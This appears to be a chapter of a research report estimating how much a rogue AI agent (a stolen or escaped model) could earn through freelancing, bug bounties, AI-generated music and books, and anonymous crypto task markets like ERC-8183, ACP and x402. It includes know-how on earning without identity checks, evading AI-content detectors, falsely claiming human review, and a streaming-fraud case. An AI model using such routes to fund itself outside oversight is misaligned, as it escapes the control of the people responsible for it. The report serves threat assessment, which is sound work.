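### Someone to answer for the job

Clients may also pay a person because they don't know exactly what they need, can't check the result, or want somebody to blame. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives accountability and customers' wish for human contact as reasons people might keep jobs whose tasks AI can do. In July, Upwork reported that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgment while putting pressure on task execution.

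The best explanation of why a shop would pay $200 for a script that needs $3.20 of computing is that the owner may not know how to test it. The owner might spend two hours producing a script that drops a tenth of the stock without warning. Paying someone else to check for such errors can be worth much more than the code.

An agent that is skilled at defining and checking jobs can sell that skill, though Epoch AI's tests suggest that leading models still lack much of it. As models improve, the rogue agent would get better at this, but so would the public product, which could ask the shop's owner the right questions and test the script itself. This part of the premium may therefore shrink within a few years.

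The premium for having someone accountable for mistakes should last longer, because better models don't change who is legally responsible. But a rogue agent has no legal person behind it, so most of this premium would go to human freelancers and companies that sell AI work openly.

### A model better than any on sale

If the rogue agent is a stolen or escaped copy of a model that its developer hasn't released, clients can't rent anything as good, so the first step of the argument fails.

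The Remote Labor Index indicates how large such a lead could be. Between July and November 2026, the best score rose from 38 projects (Claude Fable 5) to 99 (Fable 5.2). If somebody had stolen a model as good as Fable 5.2 in July, it could have done at least 61 projects that Fable 5 could not. The agent would have competed only with people for those jobs, at the prices people charge.

That lead would have lasted about four months. At $680 a week after fees, one account would have earned about $11,600 in that time, and 100 accounts about $1.2 million, before computing costs. To earn this much, the agent would have needed working accounts and a steady flow of jobs from the first week, but it might have spent much of its lead collecting its first reviews.

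This is the strongest reply to the argument about falling prices while the agent's lead over public models lasts, but that lead is short when public models improve this quickly. It would last longer if developers kept their best models private for a year or more, or if a government restricted their sale. Otherwise the agent would have to improve itself as fast as AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power.

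### Clients who are slow to adopt AI

Many clients still pay for work that a public model could do. They posted 75,268 entry-level jobs on Upwork in the first half of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Some don't know what current models can do, some tried an older one and gave up, and others don't want to learn how to use them.

The number of such jobs fell 29.3% in a year. At that rate, it would halve every two years (0.707² ≈ 0.5). Clients spend up to about $230 million a year on simple fixed-price jobs under $500 on Upwork. If that spending shrank at the same rate, it would be about $115 million after two years and $57 million after four. The decline could speed up, because the newest models can do far more than the ones clients were replacing freelancers with in early 2026.

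When clients are slow to adopt AI, the number of jobs holds up better than the price. A shop owner who has never used AI may still get dozens of bids, many of them from freelancers who have. If one of those freelancers can deliver the script after half an hour's work, he can offer it for $60 and still make about $95 an hour after fees and computing costs, not counting his bids. An agent that needs $78 to break even would lose the job to him.

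## Bug bounties and vulnerability research

Selling security research avoids some of these problems. A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays to whoever first reports a valid security flaw in its software. The organisation sets the reward, so a rival can't take the job by charging less. An agent doesn't have to pay for bids, and even an unknown account can earn money from its first valid report.

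### From report to payment

Suppose an agent finds that a company's website lets one customer see another's invoices. It first has to read the scope of the company's bug bounty programme, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify and may also ban automated tools.

The agent then writes a report, which *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes as a title, details of the flaw and steps for reproducing it. Next, security staff triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw and deciding how serious it is. They may exchange messages with the reporter for weeks or months. Security leaders surveyed by HackerOne (2026), a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, reported that validating a critical flaw takes 30 hours on average.

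Triage usually ends in one of four ways:

- The programme accepts the report and rates the flaw from low to critical, which largely determines the reward.
- It marks the report as a duplicate because somebody else reported the flaw earlier. Duplicates normally earn nothing.
- It marks the report as informative, meaning that the behaviour is real but doesn't qualify for a reward.
- It rejects the report because there is no valid flaw.

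Some organisations run disclosure programmes, which accept reports but don't pay for them.

Reporters usually also face identity and tax checks like those on freelance platforms, which is why Aurora, one of the agents that looked for paid work, ruled out most bounty programmes. These checks may not always reveal who the reporter is. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, describes a $20,000 payment to a pseudonymous researcher who claimed to be in Japan but whose device appeared to be in China. Sophos later found that attackers had already been using the flaw, and it could not rule out a connection. Cases like this give programmes a reason to ask more questions before they pay.

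### Yearly totals and who gets the money

| Who paid | Period | Total | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations on HackerOne | July 2025 to June 2026 | $89.1 million | Average of $1,090 the year before |
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | Up to $605,000 for one report, in 2022 |
| Sophos, through the platform Bugcrowd | 2025 | $59,400 | Average of about $1,140 |
| Smart-contract projects | 2023 | Over $65 million | Average of about $13,000 for a critical flaw |

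HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) is the source for the HackerOne average, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* is the source for Google's largest payout. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. The figures for them cover the whole sector and come from SQ Magazine, which compiles statistics from other sources. Immunefi, a bounty platform, serves more than 330 smart contract projects.

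HackerOne reported in 2024 that crypto bounties at the 95th percentile reached $1 million. That is hard to reconcile with an average of $13,000 for a critical flaw, unless the $1 million is what projects offer rather than what they pay. In 2025, for example, Sophos offered up to $80,000 but paid at most $8,000 for a single report.

The four totals add up to about $171 million a year. Even if Bugcrowd's clients paid as much as HackerOne's, the sum would be about $260 million, or 7% of what clients spend on Upwork. An agent that won 1% of that $260 million would receive $2.6 million a year.

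A few people collect much of this money. Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne* (2025) reports that the top 100 hunters on HackerOne earned about $32 million in a year, an average of $320,000 each and 40% of the total. Google's top hunter earned $811,000 in 2025, according to Dominguez's *AI Made Bug Bounties a Six-Figure Skill Overnight* (2026). About 420 researchers took part in Sophos' programme in 2025, but it rewarded only about 52 reports, so at least seven in eight participants got nothing.

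Payouts are just as unequal across programmes. According to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*, the 100 largest programmes on HackerOne paid $51 million of the $81 million in bounties awarded in the year to June 2025. The other 1,850 or so paid an average of about $16,000. An agent that avoided the crowded programmes would find little money in most of the others.

### XBOW's first place on HackerOne

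In June 2025, an AI agent built by the startup XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. It also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025). Many people took this as a sign that AI could make a living from bounties.

The ranking measures reputation rather than income, and reputation depends on how many reports a hunter files and how many of them programmes accept. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026) reports that XBOW's account had earned less than $40,000 since February 2024. The essay comes from someone building a competing company, but XBOW's founder also told CyberScoop that the agent had earned less in bounties than it cost to run (*Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*).

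XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* helps explain the low income. The agent submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Programmes had resolved 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, mostly in disclosure programmes that don't pay. They marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as informative. At HackerOne's average bounty, the 433 accepted reports would have earned about $470,000, more than ten times what XBOW received.

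XBOW's staff also helped interpret each programme's rules and choose targets, and they reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. Even so, one programme removed XBOW because automatic scanners weren't allowed. A rogue agent could claim that a person had checked its reports, but it would have to do the checking itself.

By August 2025, XBOW had shifted its focus to selling its agent to companies that want to test their own software. Despite its first-place ranking, the startup evidently expected to earn more from customers than from bounties.

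### BountyBench and the results of 2026

BountyBench measures what agents could earn if they found flaws before anyone else. Zhang, Ji and colleagues rebuilt 25 real software systems as they were when bounty hunters found 40 flaws in them, for which companies paid between $10 and $30,485 each. They then gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task.

The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, succeeded on five of the 40 tasks. Those five bounties were worth $3,720, and the computing for all 40 tasks cost $123. Memory of published reports probably explains little of the agents' success, since flaws published after the models' training data ended accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700 in bounties across all eight agents.

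The agents did much better at repairs. When given a description of each flaw, Codex with the o4-mini model fixed 36 of 40, worth $14,422, at a cost of $21. Some programmes reward fixes as well as reports. But a company that already knows about a flaw can run the same agent for about 50 cents, so it has little reason to pay an outsider much for the repair.

Finding flaws looks very profitable in this test. A search cost about $3 and an average find was worth $744, so the agent could search about 240 systems per find and still break even. It succeeded one time in eight, but it would succeed less often in practice because the researchers picked systems that they knew contained a valuable flaw. It would also have to compete with other bounty hunters, which it didn't do in the test.

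FireCompass (2026), a company that sells security testing, ran its agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026 for about $5,000 a month. In the main quarter, the agent filed 150 reports, each checked by a person first. Programmes accepted 19 and marked 58 as duplicates, so other hunters had already reported three-quarters of the genuine flaws it found. If duplicates were that common for the BountyBench agent, it could afford only about 60 searches per new flaw, not 240.

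FireCompass does not say how much it earned in bounties. At HackerOne's average of $1,090, the 19 accepted reports would have earned about $20,700, while computing cost $15,000 and the reviewers also had to be paid. If the agent had been the first to report all 77 genuine flaws, it would have earned about $84,000. FireCompass attributes many of the duplicates to its reviewers working only one shift a day, which left finished reports waiting. A rogue agent could file without waiting for review, but it would also file more mistaken reports.

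Human bug hunters' results vary widely. A researcher called Brutecat says he received over $500,000 from Google in under three months with help from an AI system, according to TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026). Google has not confirmed the total. By contrast, *The bug bounty market is bifurcating* describes finding seven publicly catalogued flaws for $96.

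In October 2025, Anthropic ran agents on 2,849 new smart contracts with no known flaws. They found two flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694, and the computing for the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476. The $218 difference is simulated profit from theft, so it doesn't count as legitimate income. If the contracts' owners had paid a bounty of a tenth of the money at risk, the agent would have earned $369, about $3,100 less than its computing cost.

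### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies because of the risks of a wider release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the companies used the model to look for flaws in their own software.

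Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, which proves that the flaw can be used. It estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The improvement in discovery is less certain. In May, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, so the companies may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. When the model examined curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

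Better exploits still help a bounty hunter, since a report with proof is easier to accept. Epoch AI concludes that the model raises fewer false alarms than earlier ones and is better at judging how serious a flaw is, and an agent needs both skills if no human reviews its work.

The credits matter more for the market because they are worth more than all the bounties paid through HackerOne in a year, and companies will not have to pay hunters for any flaws they find with them.

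A rogue agent may not need to steal such a model. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies no longer think these abilities can be restricted to well-meaning users. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones, as Mantell and Stewart estimated, a rogue agent could have run something close to Mythos Preview by about November 2026, but so could every other bounty hunter.

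### Why a large reward can be worth little

If n hunters run equally good and equally fast agents on the same software, each has a 1/n chance of reporting a given flaw first. With a reward of B and a search cost of c, a hunter breaks even only if

B ÷ n ≥ c.

If 20 hunters each spend $50 searching for a flaw with a $1,090 bounty, each can expect to earn $54.50, a small profit. With 22 hunters, expected earnings fall to $49.55 each, a small loss. Such crowding is likely because 91% of the hunters surveyed by YesWeHack, a European bounty platform, use AI tools. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has complained that many people report the same flaws after using the same tools, according to *The World of Bug Bounty* (2026).

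Running more copies of an agent doesn't solve this problem, because copies that search the same software will tend to find the same flaws, and a bounty programme pays for each flaw only once. The copies have to search different software, and few programmes pay well.

The company that owns the software can search new code before releasing it, and so before hunters can. Sophos points out that the company can also give an agent the source code, which outsiders don't see if the product is closed. In the example above, the company spends $50 to avoid paying $1,090.

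Even successful hunters can't count on a steady income. An agent whose yearly earnings depend on one $30,000 reward may run out of money for computing before it finds the flaw. It may also wait months while the programme checks its report.

### How programmes reacted to AI reports

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. *Computing* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or low-quality. Sophos' engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vividly described flaw that turned out to be invented.

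Some programmes stopped paying. curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, after almost seven years. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) describes the decision as an attempt to reduce the burden of bad reports. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved it back in March without restoring the bounty (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports.

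In October, Google suspended bounties for most flaws in its open-source software until 2027. The bounties had paid between $100 and $31,337. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid." Google's other programmes remain open, and it suggested researchers use those or its scheme for rewarding fixes.

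According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in March for almost the opposite reason: AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could repair them. Software companies had funded the program since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in open-source projects, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million. The pause also stopped bounties for Node.js, a tool for running web software, whose volunteers have no budget of their own (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

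This programme was getting too many good reports, so filtering out the bad ones would not have saved it. According to HackerOne, its customers have the same problem, and their backlog of valid but unfixed flaws grew 131% between 2024 and 2026.

These closures remove work that would have suited a rogue agent, because it can download open-source code and search it for vulnerabilities on its own computer, without an account on any website. Those who report vulnerabilities in much of that code are now thanked but no longer paid.

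The programmes that still pay have become harder for newcomers. Bugcrowd limits how fast accounts can submit reports and permanently bans those that file them in bulk. According to *The World of Bug Bounty*, HackerOne planned to rank nearly all reports by the end of July, with human reviewers seeing serious reports from established researchers within hours. A new agent would wait longer and have to pay for its computing while it waited, though if the programme dates reports by arrival, it would keep its priority over later reports of the same bug.

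### Whether the opportunity is closing

Thacker (2026), in *The Future of Bug Bounty*, argues that bug bounties will disappear. He has hunted bugs for six years, and in February he expected agents to be finding most of the easy flaws within months. Companies would then run the same agents themselves. If an agent costs $50 a day and finds 80% of what people find, a company has little reason to pay outsiders for those flaws. In an earlier newsletter, he described the preceding stage, in which anyone whose bot earns more than it costs will run as many bots as possible.

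Total payouts don't yet show a decline. HackerOne's payouts rose 10% in the year to June 2026 and valid reports rose 9%, so the average payment per valid report hardly changed. Companies also keep releasing new code, and valid reports about flaws in AI products more than tripled in two years. But these figures cover only three months after the release of Mythos Preview, and Google's suspension came later still.

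Thacker's argument is strongest for flaws an agent can easily find and confirm, because a company's own agent can do the same. HackerOne's co-founder told CyberScoop in 2025 that agents struggled with flaws that depend on what a business is trying to do. FireCompass' results suggest that agents have since improved, as programmes rated none of the agent's findings in the main quarter low-severity. As agents learn to find the harder flaws, companies will be able to use them to find those flaws too.

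Bounties may still be the best-paid honest work available to a capable agent that can collect the money. A freelance account that delivers four median projects a week brings in about $680. If Brutecat's figure is right, he made more than $38,000 a week from a volume of work that wouldn't have looked suspicious for one person. An agent doing equally well would need far fewer identities than one selling scripts.

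A thief's best chance of earning bounties would be to steal a model that finds flaws no public model can. The thief could then collect many rewards within weeks, without first building up reviews as a freelancer must. But after Project Glasswing, the companies with the largest bounties might already have been using the same model on their own source code for months.

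## Income from AI-generated books, music and video

Unlike a freelance job or a bug bounty, which pays once, a song, book or video can keep earning for years because each extra copy costs the seller almost nothing. An agent also wouldn't need to be hired, so it could make its first sale without sending 50 bids or collecting reviews. One account can hold thousands of songs, so a limit of one account per person matters much less than it does for an agent selling scripts. The agent would still face identity and tax checks before it could collect the money.

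The drawback is that the agent has to finish the work before it knows whether anyone wants it. It could make a song that nobody ever listens to, whereas the shop that orders the $200 script has already agreed to pay.

### How three kinds of platform share out the money

In 2025, creators kept 55% of what advertisers paid for ads on their ordinary YouTube videos. If advertisers paid $4 per thousand views, a creator would get $2.20 and would need about 16 million views a year to match the $35,000 that one freelance account might bring in. Other people's uploads compete for the same viewers but don't change the creator's percentage. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, YouTube instead pools the ad money and divides the creators' part by share of views.

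In 2025, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, paid authors 70% of the price of most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, or about $3.50 for a $4.99 book. Books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, also earned a share of a monthly fund based on the number of pages people read. That came to a little under half a cent per page, or about 65 cents when someone finished a 150-page book. To make $35,000 a year, an author would need about 10,000 sales at $4.99 or 54,000 complete readings of a 150-page book.

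Music streaming services also pay royalties from shared pools. They generally fund these with a percentage of their revenue, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment for streaming fraud. One pool goes to songwriters and publishers and another to performers and record companies, in proportion to how often people play their songs. In an example from Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility*, a track with 1% of a month's plays on Spotify earns 1% of that month's pool.

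### What 10,000 AI songs would earn

A catalogue's yearly income from such a pool is

P × (n × v) ÷ T

where P is the pool, n is the number of songs, v is the number of plays per song, and T is the total number of plays on the service. P ÷ T is the pay per play. iMusician, a music distributor, uses €0.004 in its own example, and the sums here use $0.004.

If an agent uploads 10,000 songs and people play each one 2,000 times a year, the catalogue earns $80,000 from 20 million plays. That is more than twice what one freelance account brings in, and the songs could earn it again the next year without further work.

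This multiplication can overstate income from songs with few plays. Under Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, since April 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, plus a minimum number of different listeners that Spotify doesn't disclose. If the 10,000 songs had 999 plays each, they would earn nothing from almost ten million plays. Even after a song reaches the threshold, it earns nothing for plays in earlier months, according to Label Worx. If each song's 2,000 plays were spread evenly over its first year, it would reach the threshold in the sixth month, and the catalogue would earn about $47,000 that year rather than $80,000.

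Plays are also spread unevenly across real catalogues. If 100 of the songs had 40,000 plays each and the other 9,900 had 100 each, only the popular ones would earn anything, and the total would be $16,000. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) explains that tens of millions of tracks had been earning an average of $0.02 a month. Ten thousand such tracks would have earned $2,400 a year under the old rules and now earn nothing.

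When everyone adds songs, the number of plays per song falls, but the pay per play doesn't necessarily fall. Pay per play depends on the royalty pool and on how much people listen, and an extra song changes neither if people play it instead of another one. It falls only if total plays rise faster than the platform's revenue, as they do when bots play music all day. The table assumes that new songs are as popular as old ones.

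| Change | Plays per song | Pay per play | Yearly income from 10,000 songs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | $0.0040 | $80,000 |
| Twice as many songs on the service, same listening | 1,000 | $0.0040 | $40,000 |
| Three times as many songs, same listening | 667 | $0.0040 | $0, because no song reaches 1,000 plays |
| Same songs, but fake plays of other music add 10% to the total | 2,000 | $0.0036 | About $73,000 |

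An agent could respond by uploading more songs, but so could everyone else, and the threshold would then exclude more of them.

An income of $80,000 would also be exceptional. Spotify (2026) reported that it paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, that about 13,800 artists earned at least $100,000 from it, and that the 100,000th-highest earner made about $7,300. Artists who had been releasing music for more than a year received over 90% of the royalties for self-released music. An agent would therefore probably wait longer for much of its income than it would for payment for a script.

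### How much people listen to AI music

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the best figures because it tries to detect every AI-generated track. In January 2025 it received about 10,000 a day, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*, and by April 2026 it received 75,000 a day, or 44% of all new tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives a June figure of about 90,000 a day. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that AI tracks made up more than half of uploads for the whole month, but Deezer's notes give that share only for peak days.

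Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. If both figures hold now, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer.

Spotify doesn't publish such a share. If its share were the same, AI songs would earn between $17 million and $50 million a year from Spotify's $11 billion, split among all the world's sellers of AI music. By comparison, an agent that won 1% of the work on Upwork would receive $31 million.

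The amount per song is tiny. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. If Spotify had the same number, each would earn an average of about 40 cents to $1.20 a year, from roughly 100 to 300 genuine plays. That average would be well short of Spotify's threshold, and the 2,000 plays in the example would be about seven to 20 times as many.

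These figures probably understate how much AI music people would play if they came across it. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why AI music gets so few plays. Comparing AI music's share of new uploads with its share of all listening is also unfair, because much listening goes to older songs, nearly all of which people made.

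Listeners don't seem to reject AI music because of how it sounds. In 2025, Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell AI songs from human ones after hearing two AI songs and one real one. If they had to classify all three correctly, people tossing a coin for each song would have failed only 87.5% of the time, so some of the AI songs may have sounded more human than people expected. A year later, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data put the share who had some at 57%. A song in a playlist may get only a play or two, but people evidently choose some AI music without knowing what it is. Payment for those plays is legitimate income by the definition used here, because the listener gets the song they chose.

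Spotify's published numbers are less useful for measuring demand. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, October 2026) reported that Spotify had taken more than 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks out of its recommendations in a year and removed more than 75 million spam tracks completely. Neither figure is a count of AI songs, because people can also make spam without AI, for example by uploading many copies of one recording. The 75 million figure may not be new, since the law firm Venable (2026) cited the same number in September for an unspecified 12-month period.

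### AI channels on YouTube and AI books on Amazon

Video offers the best sign that mass-produced AI content can earn a lot of money. In November 2025, Kapwing, a video-editing software company, examined 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that published only low-quality AI videos. It estimated that these channels together earned about $117 million a year, an average of $421,000 each.

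That average is a poor guide to what a new channel would earn, because Kapwing looked only at channels that had already become popular. It also estimated revenue from view counts, and a channel can have many views without YouTube's permission to earn from ads. Still, the 278 channels had a total of 63 billion views, so many people had watched AI videos even if bots supplied some of the views. But people ran these channels, so the figures can't show whether an agent could choose subjects and build an audience by itself.

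There is better evidence of how many AI-generated books are published than of how many are sold. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 558 herbal-remedy books that appeared on Amazon between January and September 2025 and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. Its detector may make mistakes, and the company benefits when people worry about AI text. Generic advice can also easily fill a book on herbal remedies, so the share is probably much lower in most other categories. A thousand new titles could earn less than one good freelance contract if few people buy them.

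### Limits on mass-produced content

None of the four services in the table bans AI-generated work outright, but they make it harder to upload, find or earn from. The entries for YouTube and Amazon give the rules as of 2025.

| Service | Condition for payment or uploading | Labels and disclosure | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotify | 1,000 plays in 12 months and a secret minimum of listeners | "AI Persona" badges for AI-generated artists | Keeps those artists out of recommended playlists |
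| Deezer | No ban on paying AI tracks | Tags on albums | No recommendations; deletes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| YouTube | For ad income, 1,000 subscribers plus 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Creators must disclose realistic AI scenes | No ad income for mass-produced or repetitive videos |
| Amazon self-publishing | Three new titles a day | Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text and images, but Amazon need not tell readers | May remove books that disappoint customers |

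Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) describes Spotify's badges and playlist rule. The rule may cost an agent more than the 1,000-play threshold does, because unknown artists rely on recommendations to get listeners without paying for ads. If an agent spent $1 on ads for each person who tried its music, that person would have to play 250 songs for the agent to earn the dollar back.

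An agent could try to hide that its music is AI-generated. This would rarely work on Deezer, at least with the common music generators, because the company says its detector is 99.8% accurate. The detector looks for traces in the sound that people usually can't hear. Deezer also sells it to other companies, so hiding may become harder elsewhere.

Labels alone might not reduce income much, since a listener can see the label and still like the song, but filters could. Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks and their artists from a user's search results, and 45% of streaming users in its 2025 survey wanted to filter out such music. If they all used the switch and had been listening to as much AI music as everyone else, genuine plays of AI music would fall by 45%. Many people never change their settings, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

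Deezer now deletes tracks that nobody plays for six months, which prevents an agent from uploading a million songs and waiting indefinitely for a few to become popular. Amazon's limit of three titles a day is looser, since it allows 1,095 books a year from one account, but an agent that could write a thousand books in a day would still need most of a year to publish them.

Background sounds that are easy to make, such as rain for sleeping, pay badly too. According to Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*, Spotify may remove "noise" tracks shorter than two minutes or refuse to pay for them, and it pays 80% less than usual for longer ones. The 10,000 songs with 2,000 plays each would earn $16,000 instead of $80,000 if they were recordings of rain.

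Platforms could go further and stop paying for AI music altogether, which Deezer describes as a possible future step that needs careful thought. On a platform that did this, an agent would earn nothing from its songs, however popular they were.

### The case against Michael Smith

The largest known income from AI songs came mostly from automated plays. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, set up thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, used software to make them play his songs continuously, and collected the royalties. The US Department of Justice alleged in 2024 that he had obtained more than $10 million this way since 2017.

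Smith calculated his expected earnings in an email to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the 661,440 daily plays would earn $3,307, or $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, several times what a subscription costs.

He made that calculation a year before he began using AI songs. At first he used his own music and a publicist's catalogue, but thousands of plays of the same few songs attracted attention. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. By then the head of an AI music company had contracted to supply him with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, for the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' revenue. With that many AI songs, he could spread the fake plays thinly. The songs, which the supplier jokingly called "instant music" rather than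 "music", didn't have to be ones that people liked.

In February 2024, Smith boasted that his music had reached just over 4 billion plays and earned $12 million since 2019, or about $0.003 per play. The court documents don't include a count of plays by real people, but these can't have mattered much. Smith's bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At that rate, they would need only about four years to produce 4 billion.

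He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. In October, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

Smith made his millions by faking plays, so they are not evidence that honest AI music makes money. Faking the plays would have been a crime even if he had written the songs himself. Fake plays increase one person's share of the royalty pool without adding listeners, so his royalties came out of other musicians' shares. An agent that uploads 10,000 AI songs and waits for people to find them isn't faking plays, and its royalties come from listeners who chose the songs.

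Most streaming fraud doesn't seem to depend on AI either. Deezer judged 8% of all plays in 2025 fraudulent. Even if AI music had 3% of plays that year and 85% of those were fake, those fake plays would be 2.55% of all plays, or about a third of the fraud.

The case shows how slowly platforms once acted. A distribution company warned Smith about suspicious plays in March 2018 and planned to remove his music that October. A streaming platform accused him in March 2019. He denied everything each time, and the scheme continued until 2024. Platforms now have better tools and a reason to suspect any large AI catalogue, which also makes it harder for honest sellers. If a stranger's bots played an honest agent's songs, Deezer would withhold payment for those plays and might delete the songs, and the agent would have to persuade the company that it wasn't involved.

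## Crypto task markets open to anonymous agents

Unlike the platforms described so far, some crypto task markets don't check whom they are paying. An account is just a crypto wallet, which an agent can create by itself in seconds without a name, passport or bank account. Buyers pay in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.

### How one job runs

Ethereum's *ERC-8183* is a standard for the smart contracts behind such jobs. If the shop bought its $200 stock-list script this way, the job would go through five steps:

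1. The shop posts a description, a deadline and the wallet address of an evaluator, who will judge the work.
2. Agents send signed bids. The shop picks one, and the contract records the price.
3. The shop pays $200 in stablecoins into the contract, which acts as the escrow.
4. The agent delivers the script and records a reference to it in the contract, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
5. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The contract then either pays the agent, minus any fees, or refunds the shop.

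The agent gets its money as soon as the evaluator accepts the work, whereas Upwork holds payments for five days after approval. In other ways the standard protects sellers less than Upwork does. If nobody gives a verdict by the deadline, the client can get the money back, whereas Upwork pays the seller if the client doesn't respond. A rejection is also final, because the standard has no process for disputes. The shop may name itself as the evaluator, and could then read the script, reject it and keep the script and the $200.

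An independent evaluator would prevent this but create new risks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or create so many evaluators that the market often picks one of them. The evaluator can also be a program that runs tests. Nobody can bribe the program, but it works only for tasks that tests can judge, which include some code but not a logo.

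### Markets still running in 2026

| Market | What agents sell | Start | Latest sign of activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olas Mech Marketplace | Small services for other agents | February 2025 | Open in early 2026 |
| x402 | Paid access to data, software and AI models | May 2025 | A new member company in September 2026 |
| Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Jobs for other agents and for people | In use by October 2025 | Public beta expanding in July 2026 |
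| NEAR AI Agent Market | Jobs for people | Not given | Jobs posted in May 2026 |
| Superteam Earn | Entries for bounties and hackathons | Not given | Open to agents, on an undated page |

Aurora made its 25 failed bids on the NEAR market. Superteam, which lists work for projects built on the Solana blockchain, lets agents enter some bounties without an identity check. But a person has to sign in and claim any reward, so a rogue agent could win a bounty and still be unable to collect it.

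ACP and Olas have no such rule for sellers. ACP holds each client's money in a shared escrow contract and can use an evaluator, much as in the example above. Dune, a blockchain data company, described rapid growth on ACP in autumn 2025, and Forkast reports that ACP's public beta began expanding in July 2026. Olas launched a marketplace where agents can hire one another (Olas, 2025). In early 2026 it retired its oldest agents but kept the market open.

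### Selling through x402

x402 is a payment standard for purchases much smaller than a freelance job. A program requests something from a server, such as a company's address or an answer from an AI model. The server replies with a price. The program signs a payment and repeats the request, and a company known as a facilitator checks the payment, records it on a blockchain and usually covers the network fee.

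Card fees are too high for sales of a few cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is about ten times the price of a 3-cent purchase.

An agent with a server and a wallet could use x402 to sell the same stock-list tool to thousands of shops without bidding for their work, and could spend its earnings without a bank. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that AI model use is the largest category of purchases through x402, and that buyers need neither an account nor a person's approval. x402 therefore removes much of the payout problem for an agent that can find customers.

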